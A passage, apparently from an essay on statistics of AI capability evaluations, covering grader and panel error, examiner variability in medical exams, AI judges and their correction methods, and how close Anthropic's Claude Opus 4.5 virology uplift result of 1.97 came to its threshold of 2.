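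The shift is larger for small panels. Suppose three graders each give a whole mark out of 10, the cutoff is an average of 4 and the panel error is 0.4. The average can only move in steps of a third of a mark. If the true score is exactly 4, about a third of panels will average exactly 4, which counts as a trigger. Including the panels that average more than 4, the chance of a trigger is about 66 percent rather than 50. Lowering the cutoff in the formula by half a step, to 3.83, corrects for this.

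Adding more marks improves decisions more than making each mark finer. Emons and colleagues calculated how well short questionnaires would pick out patients who need treatment, in a group where half need it. With six right-or-wrong questions of modest quality, only 46 percent of the patients who needed treatment would get the correct decision at least nine times out of ten. Scoring each of the six answers in five steps raised this to 52 percent, while using forty right-or-wrong questions instead raised it to 79 percent.

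Error can also vary a lot along a scale. On the Maryland reading test, the standard error was 11 points at a score of 490 but 106 points at 650. A developer therefore needs to measure its panel error on work that scores near the cutoff. Graders may agree to within a couple of points on a hopeless plan but differ much more on a fairly good one. If a developer uses an error of 2 from the hopeless plans in the formula when the error near the cutoff is 4, it will calculate a 16 percent chance of a false alarm at 68 instead of the correct 31 percent.

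There is some evidence that a normal curve describes severity reasonably well. McManus and colleagues found that it roughly fitted the severities of 1,259 medical examiners, and Sciberras, Klimek and colleagues (2024), in *Influence of pairing in examiner leniency and stringency ('hawk-dove effect')*, found the same for 325 examiners in anaesthesiology. Lee calls it "somewhat untenable" to assume that scores from two sittings follow a joint normal curve, but he also reports a simulation in which a method based on this assumption did relatively well.

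These exams, however, add up many marks, and a panel of three is more exposed to one unusual grader. Suppose one expert in ten marks 30 points lower than the rest, and the others always agree. A model that gets 71 from the ordinary experts has a true score of 68, because the harsh ones pull the average down by 3 points. With a cutoff of 70, the correct verdict is no trigger. But 73 percent of three-person panels contain no harsh expert, so they give the model 71 and raise a false alarm. The panel error is 5.2 points, from which the formula predicts a false alarm only 35 percent of the time.

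### How often examiners change the result

Medical schools and licensing bodies have the best records of how differences between graders affect pass-or-fail results. Researchers estimate how strict each examiner is, adjust the candidates' marks and count how many results would change.

McManus and colleagues calculated this adjustment for 10,145 candidates, each of whom saw ten examiners. It would have changed 419 results (4.1 percent), turning 263 fails into passes and 156 passes into fails.

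The share can be much higher when the pass mark falls where many candidates score. Yeates, Moult and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the Effect of Examiner Variability*, studied 113 medical students who took the same exam in front of eight groups of examiners. To compare the groups, they had examiners from each one mark the same videos. For students of the same ability, the strictest group would have given an average of 18.6 out of 27 and the most lenient 20.5. When they set the pass mark at 16, at the very bottom of the students' range, adjusting scores for these differences changed one student's result. When they set it at 18.7, close to the average score of 19.5, the adjustment changed 18 results, or 16 percent.

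Using more examiners reduces the chance of a wrong verdict. Homer (2023), in *Towards a more nuanced conceptualisation of differential examiner stringency in OSCEs*, analysed an exam for international doctors who want to work in Britain. Candidates complete 18 short tasks, with one examiner for each. Adjusting for how strict the examiners were changed 10.5 percent of the results on single tasks. Over the whole exam, Homer estimated that 0.4 percent of candidates had passed in error and 3.3 percent had failed in error. An AI capability verdict that depends on two or three experts is more like a result on a single task than a result on the whole exam.

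Grader error can also move the cutoff. The same exam calculates its pass mark from examiners' scores and their overall grades, using the score that typically goes with a "borderline" grade. An earlier analysis, *Pass/fail decisions and standards* (Homer, 2022), found that examiner variation had raised the pass mark by about 3 percentage points. Removing the error changed 1,750 of 17,604 results, all from fail to pass. Homer treats the number as only a rough indication because the calculation simplified the real rules. An AI developer that sets its cutoff from graders' marks, for example by having them score human specialists' work, could have the same problem.

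These counts include only the errors that the adjustment could detect. McManus and colleagues report a reliability of 0.82. If true scores and errors are normally distributed and the pass mark is near the average, that implies about 14 percent of results were wrong, over three times the share that changed. The rest of the error comes from other sources, such as which patients a candidate happened to see.

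### How often AI judges change the result

Developers increasingly use AI models as graders. In *Thumb on the scale*, Epstein (2026) measured how often their rulings changed outcomes, using 378 player actions from a simulated crisis exercise. For each action, a judge set a target number and a 20-sided die decided whether the action succeeded. Epstein kept the die rolls fixed, so only a different ruling could change an outcome. A panel of four AI judges from different companies reversed 40 of the outcomes that a fixed rulebook had produced, or about one in ten.

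This figure compares a panel with a rulebook, not with a second panel, and it doesn't measure accuracy because the exercise had no correct answers. Epstein did measure the consistency of single judges by running them again. The judges changed 3 to 6 percent of outcomes when they started from the rulebook's number and adjusted it, and 14 to 16 percent when they chose the number themselves. A detailed rubric might similarly make AI graders more consistent, though their rulings could still be wrong.

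The panel turned 24 failures into successes and 16 successes into failures, so the total number of successes rose by only 8. A developer that checked only its graders' overall pass rate could miss most of the flips.

The panel reversed 9.1 percent of outcomes when its four judges were close together and 10.5 percent when they were far apart. The correlation between spread and flips was only 0.02, although Epstein had expected more flips where the judges were further apart. One likely reason is that a flip also depends on the distance from the cutoff. If three graders give a model 20, 35 and 50 and the cutoff is 70, they disagree badly but the verdict is fairly unlikely to flip. If they give it 68, 70 and 72, the verdict could still flip even though they agree closely.

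The number of rulings behind a conclusion mattered more. One published finding from the exercise depended on 190 rulings, and it held in all nine games under every judge's first run. Another depended on 15, and the number of games in which it held changed every time Epstein reran a judge.

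## A measured uplift of 1.97 against a threshold of 2

In a trial, Anthropic measured how much Claude Opus 4.5 helped biologists with a difficult written task in virology. The company had decided beforehand that an uplift above 2 would be an important sign of growing capability. An uplift of 2 means that people with the model score twice as well as people without it. Anthropic reported an uplift of 1.97, just below the threshold.

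### The trial and its results

The participants had PhD-level training in biology. One group worked with the model, while a control group had only the internet. Both had four days to write a step-by-step protocol, which graders scored from 0 to 1 against a rubric designed by Deloitte Consulting. Graders also counted critical failures, errors that would each ruin the whole procedure. A protocol could have up to 18. In its later system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic added that ten people used Opus 4.5 and eleven were in the control group, that everyone had 16 hours of working time, and that the rubric has 96 points.

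Anthropic registered two cutoffs in advance for ruling out CBRN-4, a capability threshold in an earlier version of its policy. CBRN-4 concerned substantial help to the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. The important signals would be an uplift above 2 or an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures in the group with the model. Either result would only have removed part of Anthropic's case for ruling CBRN-4 out.

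| Model | Average score with the model | Uplift | Implied control score | Critical failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.403 | 1.32 | 0.305 | 9.57 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.498 | 1.82 | 0.274 | 8.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.668 | 1.97 | 0.339 | 5.8 |

Opus 4.5 crossed neither cutoff, and Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached CBRN-4, but wrote that the case for ruling out CBRN-4 was less clear than it would like.

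### What separated 1.97 from 2

The uplift is the average score with the model divided by the control group's average. Anthropic doesn't state the control average in its account of the trial, but dividing the average with the model, 0.668, by 1.97 gives about 0.339.

The uplift would have reached 2 if the group with the model had averaged 0.678, which is 0.010 higher, or if the control group had averaged 0.334, which is 0.005 lower. On a 96-point rubric, these changes are about one point and half a point per person. If one of the ten people using the model had scored ten points more, or one of the eleven controls about five points less, the uplift would have been 2.

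A change in the control score moves the uplift about twice as much as the same change in the model-assisted score, because the control score is about half as large. The control score also depends on how the developer runs the trial. The groups in the Opus 4 trial had only two days, and Anthropic attributes the higher control score in the Opus 4.5 trial to that trial's greater length. Anthropic therefore compares each model with the control group from the same trial, which is the right choice. Dividing the Opus 4.5 score by the Opus 4 control score would have given an uplift of 2.44.

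The maximum possible uplift also depends on the control group's score. Since no protocol can score above 1, uplift cannot exceed 2 if the control group averages 0.5 or more. A longer deadline or an easier task could therefore raise the control average enough that no model could exceed the threshold.

### What a strict panel does to a ratio

It would be natural to expect a ratio to remove the effect of grader severity, since the same strict graders lower both averages. Whether it does depends on how they are strict:

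| Change in the marks | With the model | Control | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.668 | 0.339 | 1.97 |
| Both groups 0.05 lower | 0.618 | 0.289 | 2.14 |
| Both groups 0.05 higher | 0.718 | 0.389 | 1.85 |
| Both groups 10 percent lower | 0.601 | 0.305 | 1.97 |

Changing every score by the same proportion leaves the uplift unchanged, but subtracting the same number of points from every score raises it, because the control group's smaller score loses a larger share. A panel that marked everyone 0.010 lower, about one rubric point, would have brought the uplift to 2.

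Either kind of strictness could happen with a rubric. One grader might withhold five particular points because nobody gave a full explanation. If everyone would otherwise have earned those points, both groups lose the same amount. Another grader might reject a tenth of the points anyone claims, in which case the control group loses less because it has fewer points to begin with. Real panels probably do some of both, and the mix could be determined only from the graders' separate marks.

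A strict panel also tends to find more critical failures. So it can make a model look more dangerous on uplift and less dangerous on failures, while a lenient panel does the reverse.

The difference between the two averages, 0.329, has the opposite weakness. It stays the same if every score drops by 0.05, but falls to 0.296 if every score drops by 10 percent. Developers that publish an uplift should also publish both averages, so that readers can check whether the conclusion depends on using the ratio or the difference.

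### The error of a ratio

Each group's average has its own error, and both errors affect the ratio. If they are independent and fairly small, they combine like this:

relative error of the ratio ≈ √(relative error of the assisted average² + relative error of the control average²)

A relative error is the standard error divided by the average. Anthropic doesn't report how widely individual scores varied, so the following example assumes a figure. Suppose each group had ten people and their scores had a standard deviation of 30 percent of the group's average. The relative error of each average is 30/√10, or 9.5 percent, and the relative error of the ratio is √(9.5² + 9.5²), or 13.4 percent. The 95 percent range runs from about 1.5 to 2.6. (It extends further upward because errors in a ratio multiply. The range comes from dividing and multiplying 1.97 by about 1.3.)

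On these assumptions, the trial is good evidence that the model helped, since the whole range is well above 1. But we can't tell from it whether the true uplift is above 2, or even whether Opus 4.5 helped more than Opus 4, whose measured uplift was 1.82. To distinguish 1.97 from 2 with 95 percent confidence, the trial would have needed about 3,000 people in each group.

The control group may be the weaker part of the estimate. If its scores had a standard deviation of 50 percent of the average instead of 30 percent, the range would widen to roughly 1.4 to 2.8.

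Anthropic plotted a range around its result. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, Mowshowitz noted that this range was starting to include the cutoff line and that 1.97 is not that much less than 2.

### How much of the error comes from graders

Most of the error in the example comes from the participants. To separate it from the graders' error, we assume that three graders marked every protocol and that a strict grader takes the same number of points from everyone. We also use the working figures from earlier, a standard deviation of 6 points out of 100 for severity and 10 for residuals.

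Participants then account for about 70 percent of the variance in the uplift, and graders for the other 30 percent. With perfect marking, the range would still be about 1.6 to 2.5, so hiring more graders would do little to settle whether the uplift was above 2.

A different panel of graders could still have changed the verdict. If many new panels of three marked the same protocols and found an average uplift of 1.97, the middle 95 percent of their results would run from about 1.7 to 2.3, and about 42 percent of panels would find an uplift above 2.

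These figures assume that the same graders marked both groups. If one panel marked the protocols written with the model and another marked the control group's, differences in the graders' severity would no longer partly cancel, and the graders would contribute slightly more than half of the variance. A trial can avoid this without any extra grading by mixing the two groups' protocols and giving every grader some of each.

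Anthropic doesn't say in its account of the trial how many people graded the protocols, whether they all marked both groups, or whether they knew which protocols came from people with the model. A grader who knew might be more generous to one group, which would change the ratio. Publishing each grader's average for each group would answer most of these questions without revealing anything about the task.

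### Greenblatt's criticism

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thought that Opus 4.5 was very likely below CBRN-4, as Anthropic had concluded, but said he would have been much less sure from the system card alone. His confidence depended partly on assuming that the model was not much more capable than its predecessors. Anthropic's biological rule-out seemed to him to rest mostly on the virology trial, in which the model had come extremely close to the cutoff. He was also unsure how much confidence a text-based trial deserved. He wanted outsiders to review the tests and give their own judgment.

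In the card, Anthropic called the cutoffs "highly conservative", because even a single critical failure would probably make a protocol unworkable. It also warned that the ability to write a protocol may correlate poorly with the ability to carry one out.

The critical failures are a good reason not to be alarmed by 1.97. People using the model averaged 5.8 of them, so a typical protocol was far from workable, and one more rubric point would not have changed that. But the warning about text also weakens Anthropic's case, because if written protocols are a poor guide to what people can do in a laboratory, a score below the cutoff is weaker evidence that the model is safe. That makes the answer to Greenblatt's question about how much the trial could rule out less reassuring.

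*Review of the CB risk determination* made a similar request after the release of Mythos 5.1. It proposed giving an independent assessor all the non-public data and answers to follow-up questions, and cited a report by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio on one of Anthropic's risk reports as an example to follow. With that access to the data from the Opus 4.5 trial, an assessor could have calculated the error of the uplift instead of assuming the spread of scores.

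### A different score in the next system card

Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 included the earlier results for comparison, but listed the Opus 4.5 group's average score as 0.61 instead of 0.668 and its critical failures as 5.6 instead of 5.8. The Opus 4 results were unchanged apart from rounding.

The card doesn't explain the change. Anthropic's list of corrections to it, which runs to March 6, doesn't mention the trial. Neither does the list for the Opus 4.5 card, which runs to December 5, 2025. The Mythos Preview card, published in April, repeats the figure of 5.6 failures.

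Across ten protocols, the revision removed about 55 rubric points and about two critical failures. Rounding can't explain the drop of 0.058. A stricter panel is not an obvious explanation either, because it would normally lower the score but find more failures.

If the control average was still 0.339, the revised uplift is about 1.80. Anthropic doesn't give a revised control average, though, so the correct figure may be different. The revision is almost six times as large as the original 0.010 gap between the model's score and the cutoff. It lowered the score, but an equal increase would have produced an uplift of about 2.14.

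Anthropic's published results for Opus 4.6 are also inconsistent. The system card gives that model's group an average of 6.6 critical failures, but the February risk report lists 5.6, which is the system card's figure for Opus 4.5. The later Mythos Preview card again lists 6.6 for Opus 4.6. Both figures lead to the same verdict, but a difference of one failure per protocol could change the verdict for a model near the cutoff. Estimates of panel error don't include this kind of mistake, but checking published numbers against the original marks is an easy way to prevent it.

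### The failure cutoff moves from 4.5 to 1.8

In the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic also lowered the failure cutoff from 25 percent of the 18 possible critical failures (4.5) to 10 percent (1.8), so a model now had to help people write much better protocols before the result counted as a crossing. Anthropic said that it had done further analysis and consulted experts, and that the new figure better represented the obstacles people meet in turning a complex protocol into physical work. The card no longer mentioned the uplift cutoff of 2.

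The change did not affect the verdict on Opus 4.6, since 6.6 failures is above both cutoffs. People using Opus 4.6 scored lower than those using Opus 4.5, with an average of 0.52 compared with the revised 0.61, even though Anthropic called Opus 4.6 its strongest biology model to date. The Opus 4.6 group had three days instead of four, which Anthropic notes may explain some of the difference. Chance could explain the rest, since a gap of 0.09 is only about 1.2 standard errors with ten people in each group and the same assumed spread of 30 percent.

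The noise in the ratio is a reason to drop the uplift cutoff, and an uplift calculated from the later control group would have been even noisier because that group had only six people. But comparing each group with its own controls made some allowance for the deadline and the difficulty of the task, which an average failure count from the assisted group alone does not.

The new failure cutoff mattered in the Claude Mythos Preview trial, where Anthropic reported an average of 4.3 critical failures among the twelve people using the model. Under the old rule, this would have narrowly counted as an important signal of increasing capability, since two or three more failures across all twelve protocols would have brought the average back to 4.5. Under the new rule, the average was 2.5 failures above the cutoff. Even the best protocol had two critical failures, so grader noise was very unlikely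 to flip the verdict.

Anthropic moved the cutoff after a close result, but the timing gives some reason to doubt that it did so to get the verdict it wanted. It had warned in the Opus 4.5 card that it might update the cutoffs, and it published the new one two months before the Mythos Preview results. Its argument is also sound if the question is whether a protocol would work, because a protocol with four critical failures would not.

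However, Anthropic had originally described 4.5 as a signal of increasing capability, and such a signal is useful well before the protocols work. Anthropic could have adopted 1.8 for the rule-out and kept 4.5 as a warning level. Readers of the Mythos Preview card would then have learned that a model had crossed the original threshold for the first time, by a margin so small that variation among graders could explain it.

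## Pass-or-fail grading and the shift it causes in the total

The marking errors discussed so far scatter a panel's score around the true score without moving its average. When graders can only pass or fail each answer, their mistakes also shift the average, and marking more answers does not reduce the shift.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and 80 of the answers deserve to pass. The grader makes a mistake on one answer in ten, whether the answer is good or bad. She fails 8 of the 80 good answers and passes 2 of the 20 bad ones, so the total is 74 instead of 80. The mistakes don't cancel because there are four times as many good answers as bad ones.

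Any other grader with the same error rates would also give 74 on average, so 74 is the model's true score by the definition used so far. Its true rate, the share of answers that deserve to pass, is 80 percent. A developer with a cutoff of 80 percent wants to know how many answers deserve to pass, so the true rate is the better standard for identifying false alarms and missed crossings in pass-or-fail grading.

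### The size and direction of the shift

Sensitivity is the share of good answers that a grader passes, and specificity is the share of bad answers that a grader fails. Both are 0.9 in the example. A grader's passes are made up of good answers passed correctly and bad answers passed by mistake:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives:

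observed rate = (1 − specificity) + (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true rate

If a grader fails 10 percent of correct answers and passes 10 percent of incorrect ones, the observed pass rate is, on average, 0.1 + 0.8 × the true rate. A true rate of 80 percent appears as 74 percent, and a true rate of 20 percent appears as 26 percent. To reach a cutoff of 80 percent on average, a model needs a true rate of 87.5 percent, but it reaches a cutoff of 20 percent with a true rate of only 12.5 percent.

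The shift is zero at a true rate of 50 percent, where good and bad answers are equally common, so the mistakes balance. Measured scores therefore reach cutoffs above 50 percent too late, which causes missed crossings, and reach cutoffs below 50 percent too early, which causes false alarms.

A longer test can make a wrong verdict more likely. A model with a true rate of 85 percent should pass a cutoff of 80, but its expected score is 78. If the grader's mistakes are independent, a test with 100 answers wrongly fails the model about 69 percent of the time. With 1,000 answers, this rises to 98 percent, because the score varies less and is less likely to reach the cutoff by chance.

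Extra graders reduce the shift if they vote on each answer. Averaging three graders' totals still gives an expected total of 74 for the model with a true rate of 80 percent. But if the majority decides each answer and the graders err independently, the error rate falls from 10 to 2.8 percent and the expected total rises to 78.3.

Graders are often more prone to one kind of mistake than the other, which moves the point where the shift vanishes:

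true rate with no shift = (1 − specificity) / ((1 − specificity) + (1 − sensitivity))

| Sensitivity | Specificity | True 20% appears as | True 80% appears as | No shift at | 20% cutoff reached at | 80% cutoff reached at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 26% | 74% | 50% | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 42% | 78% | 75% | any true rate | 83.3% |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 22% | 58% | 25% | 16.7% | never |

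The grader in the middle row is lenient and passes 30 percent of bad answers. A model with no good answers would score 30 percent on average, so every model's average score is above a cutoff of 20 percent. The grader in the bottom row is strict and fails 30 percent of good answers. Even a perfect model would score 70 percent on average, so the developer would almost never see a score of 80 percent on a long test.

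This kind of error could have hidden an uplift above 2 in the trial of Claude Opus 4.5. Suppose the graders either awarded or withheld each rubric point, and wrongly awarded 1 percent of the points that participants had not earned. Removing those points from the averages of 0.668 and 0.339 raises the uplift from 1.97 to 2.00. If the graders wrongly awarded 10 percent, the corrected uplift would be 2.38. Earned points that the graders missed would not change the uplift.

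### Correcting the total

A developer that knows a grader's sensitivity and specificity can run the formula backwards:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the observed 74 percent, this gives (0.74 + 0.9 − 1)/0.8 = 0.80. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) proposed it for AI judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, which first appeared in November 2025.

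The developer first has to estimate the judge's error rates by having humans mark a calibration set, a sample of the answers that the judge has also marked. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, using 1,000 test answers and 200 calibration answers. The usual 95 percent interval around the raw score hardly ever contained the true rate, except near the point where the shift is zero. The corrected interval contained it about 95 percent of the time.

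The correction makes the estimate noisier, since it divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1:

variance of the corrected rate ≈ (variance of the observed rate + (1 − true rate)² × variance of the specificity estimate + true rate² × variance of the sensitivity estimate) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)²

Suppose the true rate is 80 percent, humans mark 200 randomly chosen answers for calibration, and the judge marks so many others that sampling error in the observed rate is negligible. If the judge mis-marks 10 percent of correct answers and 10 percent of incorrect ones, the corrected rate has a standard error of 2.7 points. The standard error rises to 6.1 points if both error rates are 25 percent, and to 17 points if they are 40 percent. At 50 percent, the judge's marks carry no information about the true rate, so no correction can recover it from them.

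The developer could instead ignore the judge's marks and use only the 200 human marks, for a standard error of 2.8 points. So the good judge in this example barely helps, and the weaker ones make the estimate much worse. Lee and colleagues derive a condition which implies that a judge with equal error rates must be right more than about 85 percent of the time to beat human marks alone, even at the most favourable true rate. They tested seven AI judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, and none was good enough. One judge qualified on an easier benchmark.

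In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) found much the same with newer models. They had eight models judge each other's answers to MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. Only 6 of the 56 pairings would have needed fewer human marks to calibrate the judge than to mark a sample of answers directly. In a similar test with images, none would have.

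Claude Sonnet 5, used as a judge, graded about 84 percent of GPT-5.5's answers correctly. But GPT-5.5 got about 81 percent of the questions right, so a judge that passed every answer would have done nearly as well. Calibrating Sonnet 5 would have taken four times as many human marks as doing without the judge. Developers that report only how often their judge agrees with humans may therefore be hiding that it can hardly tell good answers from bad.

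Prediction-powered inference is a less noisy alternative to the Rogan-Gladen correction. In its simplest form, the developer subtracts the judge's pass rate from the humans' pass rate on the calibration set, then adds the difference to the judge's pass rate on everything else. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that this method has lower variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction in large samples.

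This method is weak because the gap depends on the true rate. When the true rate is 80 percent, a judge with 10 percent error in both directions gives a score 6 points too low, so the developer learns to add 6. For a model with a true rate of 20 percent, adding 6 turns an observed 26 into 32, which is further from the true rate than the uncorrected score. The Rogan-Gladen correction gives 20, as long as the judge makes mistakes at the same rates on both models' answers.

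### One calibration shared across models

In May 2026, Fiedler warned in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that calibrating a judge once and using the same error rates for every later model can produce badly wrong results. Developers may be tempted to do this because expert marks are expensive.

Fiedler used biology questions from MMLU-Pro, which have known answers. Gemma 3 answered 76.6 percent correctly and Qwen 2.5 answered 71.8 percent. The judge, Mistral Large, accepted 98.8 percent of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6 percent of Gemma's. It also accepted about 60 percent of Qwen's wrong answers.

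The judge passed 69.9 percent of Gemma's answers, which is about 7 points too low. When Fiedler corrected this score with the error rates measured on Qwen, the estimate fell to 24.4 percent. At those error rates, a model that got everything wrong would still score about 60 percent, so a score of 69.9 implied a very weak model. With a cutoff of 60 percent, the raw score would have given the correct verdict, but the corrected score would have put Gemma more than 35 points below the cutoff.

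The correction also reversed the models' ranking. Gemma was 4.8 points better, but the corrected scores put it 33 points behind (95 percent interval, 19 to 49). With another judge, it came out 22 points behind. The correction divides any difference between a judge's error rates on two models by sensitivity + specificity − 1, so a weak judge magnifies the difference.

The experiment's design may exaggerate the problem. The judges saw each model's reasoning with its final answer removed, and had to say whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. If Gemma reached the right answer after poor reasoning, a judge that rejected the reasoning was marked wrong. But shared calibration also failed in mathematics, where the judge's overall quality did not clearly differ between the models. The two models were almost equally accurate there, yet the corrected scores put Gemma 9 points behind with one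 judge and 6 points behind with the other.

Calibrating the judge on Gemma's own biology answers removed the mismatch, but the judge graded them so poorly that the 95 percent interval ran from 0 to 100 percent. Prediction-powered inference, which also used Gemma's own answers, did much better and gave 81 percent. Fiedler recommends that evaluators publish the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each model, with intervals, and make weaker claims when the judge is poor. For capability thresholds, this means paying experts to mark a new sample of answers for each new model, at least until the developer has good evidence that the judge's error rates are stable.

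### A test that allows for the judge's errors

In *Noisy but Valid* (January 2026), Feng, Shen and colleagues turn the shift formula into a complete decision rule for certifying that a model's failure rate is below a chosen tolerance. A failure can be any kind of bad answer, such as a harmful one. The test starts by assuming that the failure rate is at or above the tolerance, and certifies the model only if the evidence against this assumption is strong.

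A developer could apply it to a capability threshold by counting an answer as a failure when it shows the dangerous capability, and using the cutoff as the tolerance. Certifying the model would then mean concluding that it had not crossed the threshold, and a wrong certification would be a missed crossing.

Suppose the tolerance is 20 percent and the developer accepts a 5 percent chance of wrongly certifying a model exactly at the tolerance. Humans mark 100 answers and an AI judge marks 10,000 others, the same numbers as in one of the paper's simulations. The test has four steps:

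1. Calibrate the judge. It marks the same 100 answers as the humans, who found 20 failures. The judge flags 18 of the 20 failures and 8 of the 80 other answers, so its sensitivity and specificity are both estimated at 0.9.
2. Translate the cutoff into the judge's terms. A true failure rate of 20 percent should appear as 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2, or 26 percent.
3. Allow for error in the estimates. Chance in the 10,000 marks and in the two estimated error rates gives a standard error of 3.0 points. Multiplying by 1.645, the value for a 5 percent risk on a normal curve, gives 5.0 points, so the line moves down from 26 to 21 percent.
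4. Decide. If the judge flags fewer than 21 percent of the 10,000 answers, the developer certifies the model.

An observed failure rate of 21 percent corresponds to a true rate of about 14 percent, so a model needs to be well below the tolerance to have an even chance of certification. If the developer knew the judge's error rates exactly, a true failure rate of 19 percent would give it that chance. Feng and colleagues call the loss from having to estimate these error rates the "Oracle Gap". Having the judge mark a million answers instead of 10,000 would hardly narrow the gap, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 100 human marks.

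With only those 100 human marks, a model would need a true failure rate of about 13 percent to have an even chance. The 10,000 AI judgments therefore gain the developer less than half a percentage point in this example, though a better AI judge would gain more.

Feng and colleagues prove that the chance of wrongly certifying a model is at most the chosen level, such as 5 percent, plus an amount that shrinks as the samples grow. Calling this strict control, as they do, is a little generous, because the extra amount depends on the number of human-marked failures and successes as well as the number of AI judgments. A dangerous capability that rarely appears may have only a handful of marked examples. They acknowledge that their normal approximation may be inaccurate for rare failures.

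Feng and colleagues tried the test on two small models that classify toxic comments and on a chatbot, Alpaca-7B, with larger models as judges. Wrong certifications stayed near the 5 percent level. With a good judge, the test certified more of the models that should have passed than human marks alone did, but with a poor judge it certified fewer. Versions of prediction-powered inference usually did better than this test. They prefer their own test because it makes the judge's error rates explicit, which helps a developer choose a judge.

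In one example, a small calibration set led a test to certify a hate-speech classifier with a true error rate of 41 percent, although the tolerance was 30 percent. In a sample of 25 tweets, the judge flagged all 8 of the classifier's mistakes but also 9 of its 17 correct answers. At those rates, the judge would flag about 67 percent of answers from a classifier with a 30 percent error rate. The allowance for error lowered the cutoff from 67 percent to about 46 percent. The judge flagged 44.7 percent of the large set, so the classifier passed, though it would have failed a test using only the 25 human marks.

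A simple check would have caught this mistake. If the judge flagged 53 percent of correct answers, it should have flagged at least 53 percent of the large set even if the classifier had made no errors. Applying the Rogan-Gladen correction to the observed 44.7 percent gives an error rate of −17 percent. When a correction gives an impossible result, the calibration is probably wrong, and the developer should collect more human marks before reaching a verdict.

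A follow-up paper, *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, April 2026), restricts the judge's error rates to a plausible range calculated from the human marks. This lowered the average squared error of the estimated failure rate by up to about 9 percent. Estimating separate error rates for answers the judge was more and less confident about lowered it by up to about 30 percent. The gains were largest when human marks were scarce. But if the true error rates lie outside the range, the estimate is biased.

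### When the human marks are wrong

All these corrections treat the human marks as correct. Lee and colleagues assume that humans never disagree or that some agreed procedure settles their disagreements. This assumption is reasonable for multiple-choice questions with an answer key, but experts who assess dangerous capabilities often disagree and have no such key.

Suppose the true rate is 80 percent and the AI judge is perfect, so it passes 80 percent of the answers. The human experts who mark the calibration set fail 10 percent of the answers that should pass and pass 10 percent of those that should fail, so they pass 74 percent overall. The developer compares the two sets of marks and concludes that the judge is wrong on 10 percent of the answers. With a large calibration set, the Rogan-Gladen correction and prediction-powered inference both lower the judge's score from 80 to 74 percent.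 If the cutoff is 77 percent, either method turns a correct trigger into a missed crossing.

The result would be 74 percent for any judge better than a coin toss, because each correction estimates the result the experts would have reached if they had marked everything. This helps a developer that only wants to save its experts' time, but it brings back the shift in the experts' own marks.

The choice of expert can matter more than the correction. The psychiatrists rated how clearly chatbots conveyed their own limits. With a pass mark of 3 out of 5, the strictest psychiatrist would have passed at most 8 percent of the answers and the most lenient at least 60 percent. An AI judge calibrated to one of them would give a very different verdict from a judge calibrated to the other.

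Feng and colleagues suggest that future methods could treat the correct mark as unknown and estimate it along with everything else. For now, developers can at least have two experts mark the calibration answers independently. If each expert makes independent mistakes on 10 percent of the answers, they will disagree on 18 percent of them. A high rate of disagreement therefore suggests that the marks are a poor standard for correcting a judge.

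Mistakes that the experts share don't show up as disagreement. If the judge makes the same mistakes, it looks perfect and the developer corrects nothing. *AltRA-Test* (2026), which proposes a way to check whether an AI judge can replace human annotators, acknowledges that shared mistakes limit every test that uses human marks as the reference.

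## Regression to the mean when a system is assessed again

Suppose five models all have a true score of 60, and a different panel marks each one with a panel error of 4. The highest score will average about 64.7. If a new panel then marks the model that came first, the new score will average 60. The score tends to fall even though the model hasn't got worse, because the model came first by getting a generous panel, and the new panel is no more likely to be generous than any other.

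Regression to the mean is the tendency of an unusually high or low score to be followed by one nearer the average. It matters for capability thresholds because developers are most likely to reassess models that scored high. As Lee and Harris explain, errors average zero in any group of test takers unless the group was chosen by its scores. In a group chosen for high scores, the errors are positive on average.

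### Kelley's formula

A formula named after the American psychologist Truman Kelley gives the size of the effect:

expected true score = group mean + reliability × (observed score − group mean)

The group is the set of models that the new model is assumed to resemble. The expected true score equals the observed score if the reliability is 1, and the group's average if it is 0, because the observed score then carries no information. In between, the formula moves the observed score part of the way back to the average. It multiplies a model's lead over its group by the reliability because the reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences, so on average that share of the lead is real.

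Suppose a group of models has true scores with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 8. The panel's error has a standard deviation of 4, so the reliability is 64/(64 + 16), or 0.8. If a panel gives a new model from this group a 72, that score triggers the cutoff of 70, but the model's expected true score is 50 + 0.8 × 22 = 67.6, which is below the cutoff.

A score of 72 here points to a true score under 70. The model could have scored 72 with a true score of 68 and a panel 4 points too generous, or with a true score of 76 and a panel 4 points too harsh. The two errors are equally likely, but a true score of 68 is about 16 times as common in this group as a true score of 76.

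If true scores and errors are normally distributed, the true score has a standard deviation of about 3.6 around 67.6 (the panel error times the square root of the reliability, or 4 × √0.8). The cutoff of 70 is 2.4 points, or 0.67 standard deviations, above 67.6, so the chance that the true score is at least 70 is about 25 percent.

A second panel adds its own error of 4, which raises the standard deviation to √(3.6² + 4²), or 5.4. Its score therefore has about a 33 percent chance of reaching 70, so a second panel would reverse the verdict about two times in three.

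A score of 72 is half a panel error above the cutoff. Calculating the model's chance of having reached the cutoff from that distance alone, without considering the group, gives 69 percent, which is correct only if every true score was equally likely beforehand.

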